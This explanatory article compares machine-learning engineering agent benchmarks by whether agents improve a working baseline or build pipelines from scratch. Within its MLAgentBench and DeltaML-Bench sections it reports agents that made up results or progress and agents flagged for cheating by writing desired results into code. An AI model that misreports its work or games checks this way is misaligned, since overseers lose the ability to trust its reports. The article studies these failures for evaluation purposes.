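# Improving a baseline or building from scratch: how starting code affects evaluations of machine-learning engineering agents

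## What a machine-learning engineering benchmark gives an agent

Machine-learning engineering is the work of writing programs that learn from data to make predictions about new cases. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks to test AI agents on this work. Each benchmark is a fixed set of automatically graded tasks. In some benchmarks the agent starts with a working program and has to improve it, while in others it gets the data and instructions and has to write the whole program itself.

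### One small task from start to finish

One of the seven tasks for coding agents in *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) uses Forest Cover Type, a public dataset covering 581,000 patches of forest. Each row describes one patch by 54 numbers, and a further column records which of seven types of tree cover grows there. The task is to predict the type for patches where that column is blank.

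An engineer begins by loading the table and splitting its rows into three parts, here 80%, 10% and 10%. The largest part is the training data, which a procedure uses to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the recorded types. A model can do well on those rows by memorising them, so the engineer keeps the second part, the validation data, out of training and uses it to check the model on new rows. The engineer then tunes the model, for example by making it larger or training it for longer, and keeps a change if it improves the validation result. Finally, the program writes a prediction for every row of the third part, the test data, and a grader compares these predictions with the true labels, which the engineer has never seen. The measure used for grading is called the metric. Here it is accuracy, the share of rows whose type is predicted correctly. The whole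 program, from loading the table to writing the predictions, is called the pipeline.

The right way to hold rows back depends on how the test data differ from the training data. A random tenth of the forest table is enough because the test patches resemble the training patches. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where a random sample would not work. The task, from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle, is to predict whether a Reddit comment breaks a given rule. Some rules in the test data never occur in the training data, so a random split would measure performance on an easier task than the real one. The solution printed in the paper instead holds out one rule at a time, so that every validation score comes from a rule the model has not seen.

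### Agent, scaffold and pipeline

An agent in this field is a language model together with a scaffold. The language model only produces text, and the scaffold is the program around it that supplies tools, memory and a search procedure. When the model's text contains a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats until time runs out or the model submits its work. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and calls the system that runs the scaffold a harness. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) uses "harness" for the scaffold itself. Some scaffolds let the model do little more than read files, write files and run commands, while others coordinate several agents and keep a tree of candidate programs.

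A benchmark score measures a model and its scaffold together. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o under three scaffolds on 75 Kaggle competitions, and the share of attempts that would have won a medal ranged from 0.8% to 8.7%. The choice of scaffold seems to matter less with stronger models. Brilliantov and colleagues found that a single session with a small set of tools matched or beat four elaborate scaffolds with every frontier model they tested.

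In every run, the language model writes a pipeline that trains a second model, usually a far smaller one, to make the predictions. Chan and colleagues forbid the agent to fill in predictions from its own knowledge, because a language model may have memorised the labels of a public dataset during training.

### The task package

The forest task shows the usual parts of a package.

| Part | Purpose | In the forest task |
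|---|---|---|
| Description | The problem, the files and the rules, in plain text | An instruction file, `program.md` |
| Data | Rows to learn from and rows to predict | 581,000 rows, 54 features, seven classes |
| Metric | The number to raise or lower | Accuracy |
| Evaluator | Code that computes the metric | `prepare.py`, locked against changes |
| Starting code | Program files in the folder before the run begins | `train.py`, which trains a small neural network |
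| Budget | Limits on time and hardware | 40 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU) |
| Comparison | A result to set the agent's score against | The starting script's accuracy, 0.806 |

Formal definitions of a task often have no symbol for starting code. *RLE-Bench* (2026), a set of robot-learning tasks, defines a task as a tuple $(I, E_{dev}, B, A, E_{eval}, M)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $E_{dev}$ the environment in which the agent works, $B$ the budget, $A$ the contract for what the agent must submit, $E_{eval}$ a separate environment for grading, and $M$ the verifier that grades the submission. *MARS* (2026), which describes a scaffold, defines a task as just $(I, D, M)$, for instruction, data and metric. In the *RLE-Bench* tuple, starting code would be part of $E_{dev}$. Two tasks can therefore have the same instruction, dataset and metric but give their agents very different amounts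 of finished work.

A benchmark must hide the test labels from the agent, which could otherwise copy them. Lupidi and colleagues remove the labels from the agent's copy of the data and keep them for the grader, but they show the agent the evaluation code. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) makes its evaluation scripts read-only and hides its test files from the agent. The code repository of *MLAgentBench*, an early benchmark of this kind, has one folder for the agent's files and another for the hidden preparation and grading scripts.

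Benchmarks differ more in what the agent can learn during the run about how well it is doing. Chan and colleagues provide a tool that checks whether a submission's format is valid but gives no score. A revised version of their benchmark, which OpenAI described in July 2026, allows up to three submissions and reveals the test result of each.

Budgets vary just as widely. Chan and colleagues allow 24 hours per competition, and Kampa and colleagues allow 40 to 120 minutes per task. *FML-bench* (2026) sets its budget in steps, each of which is one execution of the validation command, so extra calls to the language model between experiments don't count against it. Under a time limit, writing a data loader leaves the agent less time for training.

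An accuracy of 0.85 means little without another result to compare it with. A starting script provides one. For benchmarks without such a script, Chan and colleagues use the leaderboards of the original human contestants, and Lupidi and colleagues use the best published result, which they withhold from the agent.

### Slow and noisy feedback

In ordinary software engineering, a unit test runs a piece of code and passes or fails, usually within seconds. A machine-learning pipeline has no such test, because it can run without an error and still predict badly. Jin and colleagues say that a machine-learning solution has "no test oracle", meaning that its quality is a score on unseen data, which the agent can only estimate by training a model and validating it.

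Every estimate takes time. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that one execution on standard tasks takes nearly 200 seconds on average. They attribute this mainly to dataset size, and on synthetic tasks with only 50 to 200 examples the average fell below 15 seconds. At 200 seconds a run, an agent with a 40-minute budget could complete twelve runs if it spent no time on anything else. In compute-heavy competitions, an agent that runs one experiment at a time can test at most about 1 to 20 candidates a day, according to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026).

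The estimates also vary by chance. If a model's true accuracy is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ validation rows has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.8$ and the 58,000 validation rows of the forest table, this is about 0.17 percentage points, small enough to ignore in most comparisons. With 400 rows it is 2 points, so a gain of one point could easily be luck. Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates its score. If 20 equally good models had independent errors of this size, the best validation score would overstate its model's accuracy by about 3.7 points on average. In practice the exaggeration is smaller, because models scored on the same rows have correlated errors. Training is also random, since most neural networks start from random weights and are trained on the data in random order.

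Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which choosing the final submission by its test score, which no real agent can do, raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points over choosing it by validation score. Lucky data splits and bugs that inflate the validation score account for part of that gap. Their own system divides the labelled data into three parts and keeps the test data separate. The agent trains on the first part. Scores on the second, whose labels are hidden, guide the search, and scores on the third, which the search never uses, determine the final submission. Under that protocol, results kept improving with more time, and the researchers concluded that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noisy evaluation rather than memorised data.

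Starting code that already loads the data correctly and validates sensibly is valuable because it saves the agent some of its few runs and removes one source of misleading scores.

### The same task with and without a working script

Suppose two agents receive the forest task, with the same data, metric, evaluator and 40 minutes.

The first agent finds the `train.py` of Kampa and colleagues in its folder. The script trains a three-layer neural network that reaches an accuracy of 0.806. This is the improving setting, in which the agent receives a working baseline and must beat it. The agent can earn a valid score by running the script unchanged and submitting the result, and the *MLAgentBench* repository includes this policy to measure the baseline. Such a run shows no improvement. To improve on the baseline, the agent reads the script, looks for a weakness such as a network that is too small,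 changes the code, trains again and compares the new accuracy with 0.806.

Some packages in this setting give further help. *FML-bench* supplies the baseline's validation results and a list of the files that the agent may edit. Others give less help than they seem to. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026) asks agents to improve published baselines inside real research repositories, where the code is imperfect and the agent may have to repair it first.

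The second agent finds a skeleton. Its `train.py` contains three empty functions, named `load_data`, `build_model` and `predict`, and a comment on the format of the output. This is the from-scratch setting, in which the agent must write the pipeline itself, whether from a skeleton like this one or from no code at all. Before it can earn any score, it has to

1. work out from the description and the files which column holds the label and which rows need a prediction;
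2. write code that loads the table in a form that a model can use;
3. choose a model and write a training procedure that fits in memory and finishes well within the 40 minutes;
4. prepare the test rows in exactly the same way as the training rows;
5. write one prediction per row in the required format and hand the file in on time.

A mistake at any of these points can leave the run with no score. The agents that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 often failed to produce a valid submission, even though they could use the format checker as often as they liked.

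The list omits validation because the grader does not require it. An agent could skip it and still earn a score, but it could not tell a better pipeline from a worse one. If the package contains no validation set, the agent has to split one off from the data it was given, as *MARS* specifies. The second agent also has no number like 0.806 to compare its first result with. It can produce one, for instance by scoring a trivial model that always predicts the most common type, but agents do not reliably do this. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure pattern in which agents accept a validation score as progress without comparing it with any simple reference model.

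A benchmark's label does not reliably indicate whether the agent improves a baseline or builds from scratch. Kampa and colleagues describe their tasks as "from scratch" because, with one exception, the agent may not use pretrained weights (the internal numbers of a model already trained on other data), but the agent still starts with a working script. According to *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), *MLAgentBench* has both kinds of task, including an image-classification task that comes with a baseline implementation and a house-price task that requires the agent to code the model from scratch.

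### Why AI developers watch the results

An agent that can do machine-learning engineering could speed up the development of its own successors. Chan and colleagues proposed their benchmark as a measure for the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use to track such abilities. OpenAI's safety report for its GPT-5.6 models uses tests with and without starting code as evidence on AI self-improvement. In one test, the agent receives a script that trains a small language model and must reach the same target in less time. In another, it receives data, instructions and computing power for Kaggle-style problems.

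Both tests are narrower than the research they are meant to represent. OpenAI notes that the first uses only a small training setup and does not demonstrate the ability to design and run training at frontier scale. Chan and colleagues note that competitions come with a clear problem statement, clean data and a fixed metric, whereas in real AI research, working out the dataset and the metric is often part of the problem.

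## Between an empty folder and a tuned baseline: degrees of starting code

In the forest example, one agent started with a script that reaches an accuracy of 0.806 and the other with three empty functions. Benchmark designers can also supply less than empty functions, or code that already performs close to the best known result. The more code they supply, the more work they have done and the more choices they have made for the agent.

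| Starting point | Work done for the agent | Choices made for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and a description | Collecting the data and stating the problem | What to predict and which metric to use |
| Data, description, sample submission and evaluator | Writing the scoring code and an example of the output | The exact output format and the exact formula for the score |
| Skeleton | Dividing the program into files and functions | The structure of the program, often the software library |
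| Trivial script that runs | Connecting the input files to an output that the grader accepts | How to read the data and write predictions |
| Competent published baseline | Building and training a model that learns from the data | A method, its settings and usually a way of validating it |
| Code near the best known result | Most of the tuning | A method that is hard to beat |

### The six starting points in practice

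An agent given only data and a task description writes every line of code itself. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a study of how agents search for solutions, tested AIDE, a scaffold that grows a tree of candidate programs. One task had a two-sentence description that gave only the goal, predicting the sale price of each house, and the error measure. With no program to build on, each run began with five separate drafts and ended with 30 programs in its tree.

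Many early errors at this stage have little to do with modelling. In *Benchmarking LLM agents on Kaggle competitions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ChatGPT received Kaggle's description of the same house-price problem, five lines of the training file and five lines of a sample submission. Its first script crashed because it looked for the sale price in the test file, which has no such column. After two rounds of fixes, the script ran and its predictions ranked in the 55th percentile of 4,480 participants.

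A sample submission and an evaluator prevent a different kind of mistake. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that tried to increase its error on a task about Parkinson's disease because nobody had told it that lower values were better. An agent that can read or run the scoring code can check such details before it trains a model.

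There is still a lot to do between the raw files and a usable data loader. *Agent K*, a system that enters Kaggle competitions given only their web address, has a separate setup phase for this work. In that phase the agent

- downloads the data and summarises the competition's pages;
- works out whether the inputs are tables, text or images;
- separates the inputs from the values to predict, and writes code that converts those values into numbers and back;
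- writes the metric and the code that produces the submission file.

Tests written by the developers check each stage. For images, one test confirms that the agent's table has an identifier column and that every listed path leads to a real image. A later test tries to load one batch of data, and if it fails, the agent has to go back several stages. Feature engineering, training and tuning start only after this setup. When a benchmark supplies a data loader and an evaluator, most of the setup phase is already done.

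A skeleton requires the agent's program to include certain functions, which can rule out some designs or make them awkward. The benchmark of Kampa and colleagues provides a working script rather than a skeleton, but it similarly requires the agent's code to contain a function called `build_model` and to save its trained model in a form that the evaluator can load. On the forest task, GPT-5.5 met this requirement by wrapping a neural network and two other kinds of predictor in a single model object. Few runs failed outright, and most of those failed because the agent had saved a model under names that the evaluator did not recognise.

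The next step up is a trivial script that runs. It reads the data and writes a file that the grader accepts, but the predictions are placeholders. Huang and colleagues may have supplied some starter scripts of this kind, since they say that a script produces either a baseline model's predictions or "dummy predictions". The agent doesn't have to work out the file formats, but it still has to do all the modelling.

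When an agent starts from a competent published baseline, someone else has already done the modelling too. Moukpe and colleagues give the agent a research paper, its code repository, the dataset and the published result. One of their tasks starts from a method that classifies car models with 76.72% accuracy. The agent can read in the paper why the researchers designed the method as they did, which it could not learn from a script alone. *MLRC-Bench* also starts from a reliable baseline method, and adds the top human solution as an upper reference point.

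The last starting point is a competent baseline that leaves little room for improvement. In the time-series task of Kampa and colleagues, agents forecast electricity-transformer temperatures, starting from a simple linear model with an error of 0.384. The published reference is 0.375. Three of the seven agents in the study had a higher average error than the script they started from.

A description of starting code should specify which parts the agent may change, because some of the supplied choices are only defaults and others are fixed. An agent may replace the forest script's neural network, but it may not edit `prepare.py`, which determines how the data are split and scaled. In *FML-bench*, if an improvement would require changing a read-only file, the agent has to find a workaround, such as a wrapper or a configuration setting.

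### A test for classifying a task

Two questions are enough to classify most tasks:

1. Does the unmodified code run to the end, in the agent's own environment and within its budget, and earn a valid score?
2. If it does, is that score better than a trivial guess?

A trivial guess ignores the inputs. It is always the most common label when the metric is accuracy, and the average of the training values when the metric is squared error. For some metrics, the score of a trivial guess is known in advance. For instance, any guess that ignores the inputs gets an AUROC of 0.5, where AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

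A task belongs to the improving setting if the unmodified starting code earns a valid score, and to the from-scratch setting if it doesn't, however many files the agent receives. If the score is valid but no better than a trivial guess, the designers have supplied a working pipeline from data to output but no useful model, so "improving the baseline" mostly means building the first useful one.

The starting scripts of Kampa and colleagues meet both criteria. In the forest data, the most common tree type covers about 49% of patches, so the script's accuracy of 0.806 is far better than the 0.49 from always guessing that type. Their image-classification script has an accuracy of only 0.343, but the task has 200 equally common classes, so guessing would score 0.005. On a task about molecules that inhibit HIV, the script has an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

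Training is random, so when the two scores are close, the designers should run the script several times and check that its advantage over the guess is larger than the variation between runs.

The test does not separate a competent baseline from code near the best known result. That also requires a good estimate of the best result, and such estimates go out of date. For example, the published reference for the image task is 0.627, but Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.690 on it. Kampa and colleagues also warn that their references come from experiments with different setups. The boundary between the last two rows of the table is therefore a matter of judgement.

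### MLAgentBench: both settings in one benchmark

Later papers usually cite *MLAgentBench* as the example of improving a baseline, although it has both kinds of task. Huang and colleagues released it in October 2023 with 15 tasks. Two of these involved building research tools, such as a program that reviews literature, and had no numerical score. The version published in 2024 has 13 tasks.

At the start of a run, the system copies the task's files into a workspace. The agent can read, write and edit files, run Python scripts and declare a final answer. In the 2023 experiments, agents based on Claude 1 could take up to 50 actions per run and those based on GPT-4 up to 30, because GPT-4 was more expensive. The grader scores whatever is in the workspace at the last step. A run counts as a success if it improves on the starter code's average result by more than 10%.

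That definition assumes the starter code produces a result. According to the appendix of the 2023 paper, the code for four tasks "does not run by itself". These are house-price and spaceship-titanic, both introductory Kaggle competitions; imdb, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative; and fathomnet, a recent Kaggle competition. For these four, Huang and colleagues used the result of a trivial random prediction as the baseline.

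| Starting code in the 2023 version | Tasks | What the agent has to beat by more than 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A script that produces a valid result | cifar10 (small images), ogbn-arxiv (a network of papers), three recent Kaggle competitions, CLRS (learning classic algorithms), BabyLM (a small language model) | The script's average result |
| A working program that is slow | llama-inference, vectorization | The program's running time |
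| Code that does not run by itself | house-price, spaceship-titanic, imdb, fathomnet | A trivial random prediction |

By the classification test, nine of these tasks are in the improving setting and four in the from-scratch setting. Chan and colleagues later wrote that the benchmark provides a simple baseline solution for each of its 13 tasks, which overlooks the four exceptions. The *MLAgentBench* repository measures the baseline by running the script unchanged, which would produce no score for those four tasks, at least as the 2023 appendix describes them.

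Reaching the 10% threshold is therefore evidence of different skills on the two tasks. On cifar10, the agent has to improve a working image classifier. One of the agent's logs lists a baseline accuracy of 51.80%, so it needs about 57% if the 10% is a relative gain. On imdb, the agent has to write a classifier and get it working at all. The baseline there is a random prediction with 50% accuracy, so the same gain requires 55%, which almost any classifier that has learned something from the reviews would reach.

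A low threshold did not always make a task easy for the agents of the time. In the 2023 experiments, success rates on the recent Kaggle competitions and BabyLM were between 0% and 30%. One of those competitions was fathomnet, where the agent only had to beat a random prediction. BabyLM came with a working script, but the GPT-4 agent never succeeded on it. The same agent succeeded in almost 90% of its runs on ogbn-arxiv. It had only eight runs per task, so each run moved the success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

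Agents that started with working code still made basic errors. Huang and colleagues read through the Claude 1 agent's cifar10 runs and found that in about 40% the agent got stuck debugging its own changes. In another 20% it made up results or progress. One agent reported an accuracy of 26.35% as a 10% improvement, although the baseline of 51.80% was listed directly above. On the easier tasks, agents that kept a log of their work did worse than agents without one. The researchers observed that the log made agents more likely to attempt large changes and then get stuck fixing them.

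The 2024 version compared seven language models. Claude 3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5% across the tasks. Rates ranged from 100% on well-established older datasets to 0% on recent Kaggle competitions that may have appeared after the model's training. Huang and colleagues emphasise the age of the datasets as an explanation, which is plausible because a model may have seen many solutions to an old problem. But the tasks also differ in starting code, difficulty and the result to beat, so the 37.5% average can't be read as a measure of how well agents improve baselines.

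These numbers are now largely outdated. *MLExpert* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, earned medals in 77.3% of its attempts at 22 Kaggle competitions, where the agent has to build the whole pipeline.

*Agent K* later criticized the benchmark's comparison values, objecting that the baseline "can sometimes represent minimal predictive performance, such as random predictions". It prefers to rank agents against human competitors on Kaggle's leaderboards. The 2023 appendix confirms that the objection is correct for house-price, spaceship-titanic and fathomnet, but it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. On cifar10, which has ten classes, the baseline's accuracy is 51.80%, while random guessing would give 10%.

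*Agent K* also criticizes the predefined scripts for guiding the agent towards a particular approach. This criticism applies best to the tasks with real baselines, where a weak comparison value is less of a problem. A leaderboard would not fully solve either problem. It provides a demanding comparison, but an agent that starts with a good script could still finish at the same rank as one that starts with nothing.

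### Code from scratch and weights from scratch

Papers also use "from scratch" to describe a model's weights rather than its code. Training a network "from scratch" traditionally means starting from random weights instead of adapting a pretrained network, regardless of who wrote the training program.

Kampa and colleagues use "from scratch" to mean without pretrained weights, which their benchmark bans. Their table comparing it with four other benchmarks has a "From scratch" column. Their own entry is 6/7 because one task is exempt from the ban. MLE-bench, the Kaggle benchmark of Chan and colleagues, is marked with a cross.

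Chan and colleagues say the opposite about their benchmark, MLE-bench, writing that it "requires agents to attempt the task from scratch". They are contrasting it with *MLAgentBench* and mean that the agent receives no baseline solution. Their rules forbid looking up solutions online but do not forbid pretrained weights. Both labels are correct, because agents write their own code but can start from trained models. In most of the benchmark by Kampa and colleagues, agents are given starting code and train their models from scratch.

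The two properties are independent, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Pretrained weights allowed | Pretrained weights banned |
|---|---|---|
| Working baseline supplied | The segmentation task of Kampa and colleagues; cifar10 in *MLAgentBench* | The other six tasks of Kampa and colleagues |
| No working baseline | The tasks of Chan and colleagues and Lupidi and colleagues; imdb in *MLAgentBench* | The forest task with three empty functions |

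The phrase "from scratch" can be confusing, as the imdb task shows. Huang and colleagues expected the agent to write the model "from scratch", but in the same sentence they say that this involves adapting BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text, so the agent wrote new code but used existing weights.

A working script saves the agent programming and prevents failures such as an output file in the wrong format, while pretrained weights save computation and data. In the segmentation task of Kampa and colleagues, the agent must label every pixel of an image, with about 1,464 training images and a limit of 80 minutes. The researchers judged that nobody could train a competitive model from random weights under those limits, so they supplied two pretrained networks, one of which their baseline script uses. On their image-classification task, where pretrained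 weights are banned, the agent has to design and train a network that learns to recognise edges, textures and shapes from scratch.

The age of the available weights also matters. Lupidi and colleagues let agents use pretrained models from Hugging Face and store some of them locally, but the newest model in that store is from 2021. An agent working from this store gets much less help than one with access to current models, even though the rules allow both to use pretrained weights.

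In what follows, "from-scratch setting" refers only to code.

### Hard cases

Suppose Kampa and colleagues deleted `train.py` from the forest task and kept `prepare.py`. The agent would have loaded, split and scaled data, and a locked evaluator that scores a saved model. No file in the folder would earn a score as it stands, so the task would count as from-scratch. But it would be much easier than starting from the raw table. Of the five steps the second agent faced in the earlier example, only choosing and training a model would remain, along with saving it correctly. Anyone reporting a from-scratch result should therefore say whether the agent had a data loader and an evaluator.

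A sample submission raises the reverse problem, because the grader may accept and score it even though the agent has no code. Chan and colleagues use the sample submission's score as the bottom of the scale in one of their analyses, but their rules require a model to produce the predictions, so an agent can't hand in the file itself. The classification test applies to code, so a file of placeholder predictions does not count.

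A baseline that crashes is harder to classify. Like a skeleton, it fails the first question, but it may contain a complete and carefully chosen method with one wrong line. The agent's main job is then to find the fault. *BuggyMLE* (2026) inserts such bugs to make tasks harder. It is best to treat these tasks as a separate group and report two scores: what the code earns as supplied, if anything, and what it earns after the smallest repair that makes it run.

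Whether a baseline works can also depend on the machine and the time limit. Moukpe and colleagues started with about 380 candidate papers and had people try to set up each repository within 15 to 20 minutes. They discarded those with missing modules, inaccessible data or training that would not start, which left 48. This check confirms that training starts, but not that it finishes or reproduces the published result. They accepted repositories with an estimated training time of up to 24 hours, while the agents' runs lasted 6 or 12 hours. A baseline that needs 20 hours would pass this screening and still fail the first question of the classification test, because the agent could not run it to the end to reproduce the published result it has to beat.

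Finally, a prompt may describe a baseline without supplying it. In the imdb task, for example, the instruction to adapt BERT settles the most important modelling decision. By the test, this is still the from-scratch setting, because the prompt supplies no runnable code and the agent has to write the loader, the training procedure and the output code. But the result is weak evidence of whether the agent would have chosen a good model without the hint. Lupidi and colleagues avoid this problem by withholding both the method and the score of the best published solution.

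The answer changes if the prompt contains the program itself. An agent that can paste the text into a file, run it and earn a valid score has a working baseline, even if its folder started empty. Chan and colleagues ask developers who use their benchmark to disclose any partial or complete solutions in the agent's prompt. Without that disclosure, a reader could think an agent built its solution from scratch when it started from a baseline.

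## What improving a working baseline measures

To beat a working baseline, an agent has to find changes that help, and it looks for them by repeating a short cycle of experiments until the budget runs out.

### One cycle of improvement

On the forest task, a careful agent would

1. run `train.py` unchanged and check that its accuracy is close to 0.806;
2. read the script to find out what it does and which parts the rules allow it to change;
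3. look for whatever limits the result, such as training that stops too early;
4. change one thing;
5. train again and judge whether the new score differs from the old one by more than chance;
6. keep the change or restore the earlier version, and go back to step 3.

Unless an agent runs the unchanged script, it can't tell whether a later difference comes from its own change or from its machine. Benchmark designers make a similar check. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built five tasks from recent research papers by removing each paper's new method from its code and leaving the older methods as baselines. To test their setup, they put the removed methods back and got close to the published scores. In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) revise a task if any baseline fails to reach its published performance.

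The amount of code the agent has to read depends on the benchmark. The forest script is a single file. In *MLRC-Bench*, the agent works in one folder of a tidied-up repository and can run everything with one command. Moukpe and colleagues supply whole research repositories, each with its own structure and libraries.

An agent usually has to take measurements to find what limits a program. In one task from RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks that Wijk and colleagues released in 2024, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model in 300 seconds and has to make it faster. If loading the data takes 5% of that time, eliminating the loading time entirely saves only 15 seconds, so the agent should time each part before rewriting any of them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds, half the 94 seconds of the human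 reference solution.

Changing one thing at a time makes the result easier to interpret. If an agent makes two changes and accuracy rises by one point, one change may have raised it by two points and the other lowered it by one.

Judging a difference is harder, because two runs of the same script rarely give the same score. If scores vary across repeated runs with a standard deviation $s$, and the agent runs each version $r$ times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/r}$. If $s$ is 0.3 percentage points on the forest task, one run of each version gives a standard error of 0.42 points, so a gain of 0.5 points could easily be luck. With four runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.21 points and the same gain would be fairly convincing, but eight training runs may exceed the budget.

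Over a long run, the highest of many validation scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. *FML-bench* and *MLRC-Bench* therefore use validation data to choose the agent's best program, then score it on separate test data.

The last step, keeping or reverting the change, can serve as a complete search procedure. Autoresearch, an agent that Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, keeps a change if the validation score strictly improves and discards it otherwise. If the program crashes, the agent tries to fix it a limited number of times. Its only memory is the current best program.

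The cycle also depends on the agent noticing when an experiment has stopped working. On one reinforcement-learning task, the agent that Garikaparthi and colleagues tested sent more than 55 messages to check on a stalled training job, although the log showed the same line each time.

### What the starting code removes and what it adds

An agent that starts from a working baseline does not have to get a pipeline running, but it has to understand code it did not write. It may have to work out which of several configuration files the experiment uses, or why the learning rate is unusual, before it can safely change either.

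An earlier version of *FML-bench*, with eight tasks, argues for giving agents a working baseline. If a benchmark supplies only data, a good research idea can fail because of an unrelated programming mistake. A working baseline removes much of this barrier, so the score should depend more on the quality of the idea. The baselines are well known and far enough below the theoretical best to leave room for improvement. The newer version, with 18 tasks, also gives every agent the same code editor and system for running experiments.

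The argument is reasonable, but a working baseline lowers the barrier without removing it. In the newer *FML-bench* experiments, an average of 11% to 27% of steps, depending on the agent, gave no valid result because the program crashed, timed out or broke a task rule. In *ResearchGym*, 3 of the 15 main runs produced no valid result on the most important part of the task, although people had checked that the starting code ran.

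Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to separate ideas from execution by giving the agent a short description, without implementation details, of the method they had removed from the code. If the agent mainly lacked good ideas, this hint should have helped a great deal.

- On a continual-learning task, where a model must learn new classes without forgetting old ones, the agent implemented the method faithfully and reached an accuracy of 78.5%. Its best run without the hint had reached 80.4%, and the supplied baseline reaches 86.8%.
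- On a reinforcement-learning task, the agent's plan described the method correctly, but the part of the program that should have generated extra training data never produced any. The average return was 71, compared with about 4,100 for the original method.
- On a task about materials-science text, the hint did seem to help. The agent reached 83% of the original method's score, up from 49% in its best run without the hint, although this was still below the baseline.

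The researchers conclude that execution limits the agent more than ideas do. The first two results support this, but the third suggests that ideas matter too. The comparison also has only one reported run per task with the hint.

*MLRC-Bench* ran a similar test on its seven tasks, which come from competitions at machine-learning conferences. Its main score is how much of the gap between the baseline and the best human entry the agent closes. GPT-4o closed 5.4% of the gap on its own, 3.5% with ideas from human experts and 7.1% with ideas from another AI system. An agent can therefore score low on an improvement task because it failed to implement a good idea.

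### Doing nothing as a fallback

If the rules allow an agent to submit the baseline unchanged, it can be sure of a gain of zero by doing nothing. An agent that restores the last good version after every failed experiment should also finish no worse than it started, apart from noise.

A score of zero is therefore hard to interpret. The agent may have tried nothing, or it may have tried 20 sensible changes that all failed. Moukpe and colleagues count any result below the baseline as zero, as does the newer *FML-bench*, so the agent may even have made the program worse.

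Other benchmarks show these losses. In *ResearchGym*, the agent has to report results for its own proposed method, so submitting a baseline would not complete the task. In most cases, the agent's method performed worse than code already in its folder. On the reinforcement-learning task, for example, the best of three runs had an average return of 1,407, compared with 3,395 for the baseline.

*MLRC-Bench* also reports negative scores. On a task about making a model forget part of its training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best score in eight trials was −94.7%, almost as far below the baseline as the best human entry was above it. On another task, six of the seven agent setups had the same score, −4.9%. They may have submitted nearly identical programs, perhaps ones that barely differed from the starting code.

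### How often agents beat the baseline

RE-Bench assigns a score of 0 to the starting solution and 1 to a strong human-written reference solution. In the original study, 82% of the human experts' 71 attempts scored above zero, while most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero.

Newer models do far better. Google DeepMind reports average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so both were better on average than the human reference solutions. These averages mostly reflect the best of many attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the company used five of the seven tasks and gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each. The company counted only the best attempt on four tasks. On the fifth, it used the average of the attempts because the agent could not see its own scores and so could not have picked its best attempt.

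Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page scores each run as a success or a failure, using run logs published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. GPT-4o succeeded in none of its runs and o1-preview in about 1%. The rate was 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Because the top rate is so close to the maximum, pass-or-fail scoring can no longer distinguish the strongest models. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in only 35% of its runs, which shows that an agent with an excellent best result can still fail most of the time.

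*ResearchGym* found the same gap between an agent's best run and its typical run. An agent based on GPT-5 had 12 hours and $10 of model use for each attempt, and it beat the strongest supplied baseline in 1 of 15 runs. The task in that run was to improve a method for explaining a model's predictions on time series. On one of the two main measures, the agent scored 0.589, above both the baseline's 0.448 and the 0.463 of the method in the paper the task came from. On the other, its best score was 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

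The best agent in *MLRC-Bench* used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024 and closed an average of 9.3% of the gap to the top human entry across seven tasks. Most of that average came from rainfall prediction, where it closed 43.1% of the gap. Its scores on the other six tasks ranged from −1.1% to 12.9%.

Moukpe and colleagues varied the scaffold and the length of the runs in their benchmark, *DeltaML-Bench*. They compared Modular, a fairly simple scaffold, with their own ARG scaffold, which explores several lines of solutions and can return to earlier ones. They ran each of the 48 tasks either four times for up to 6 hours or twice for up to 12 hours. A run counted as a success if it beat the published baseline by any amount. They also checked whether agents had cheated, for instance by writing the desired result into the code.

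| Model and scaffold | Success, 6-hour runs | Flagged as cheating, 6-hour runs | Success, 12-hour runs | Flagged as cheating, 12-hour runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Modular | 9.4% | 10.9% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Modular | 24.5% | 33.3% | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 0% | 19.8% | 0% |

GPT-5 looks much worse than Claude Sonnet 4 with the Modular scaffold, but with ARG it looks slightly better in the shorter runs and far better in the longer ones.

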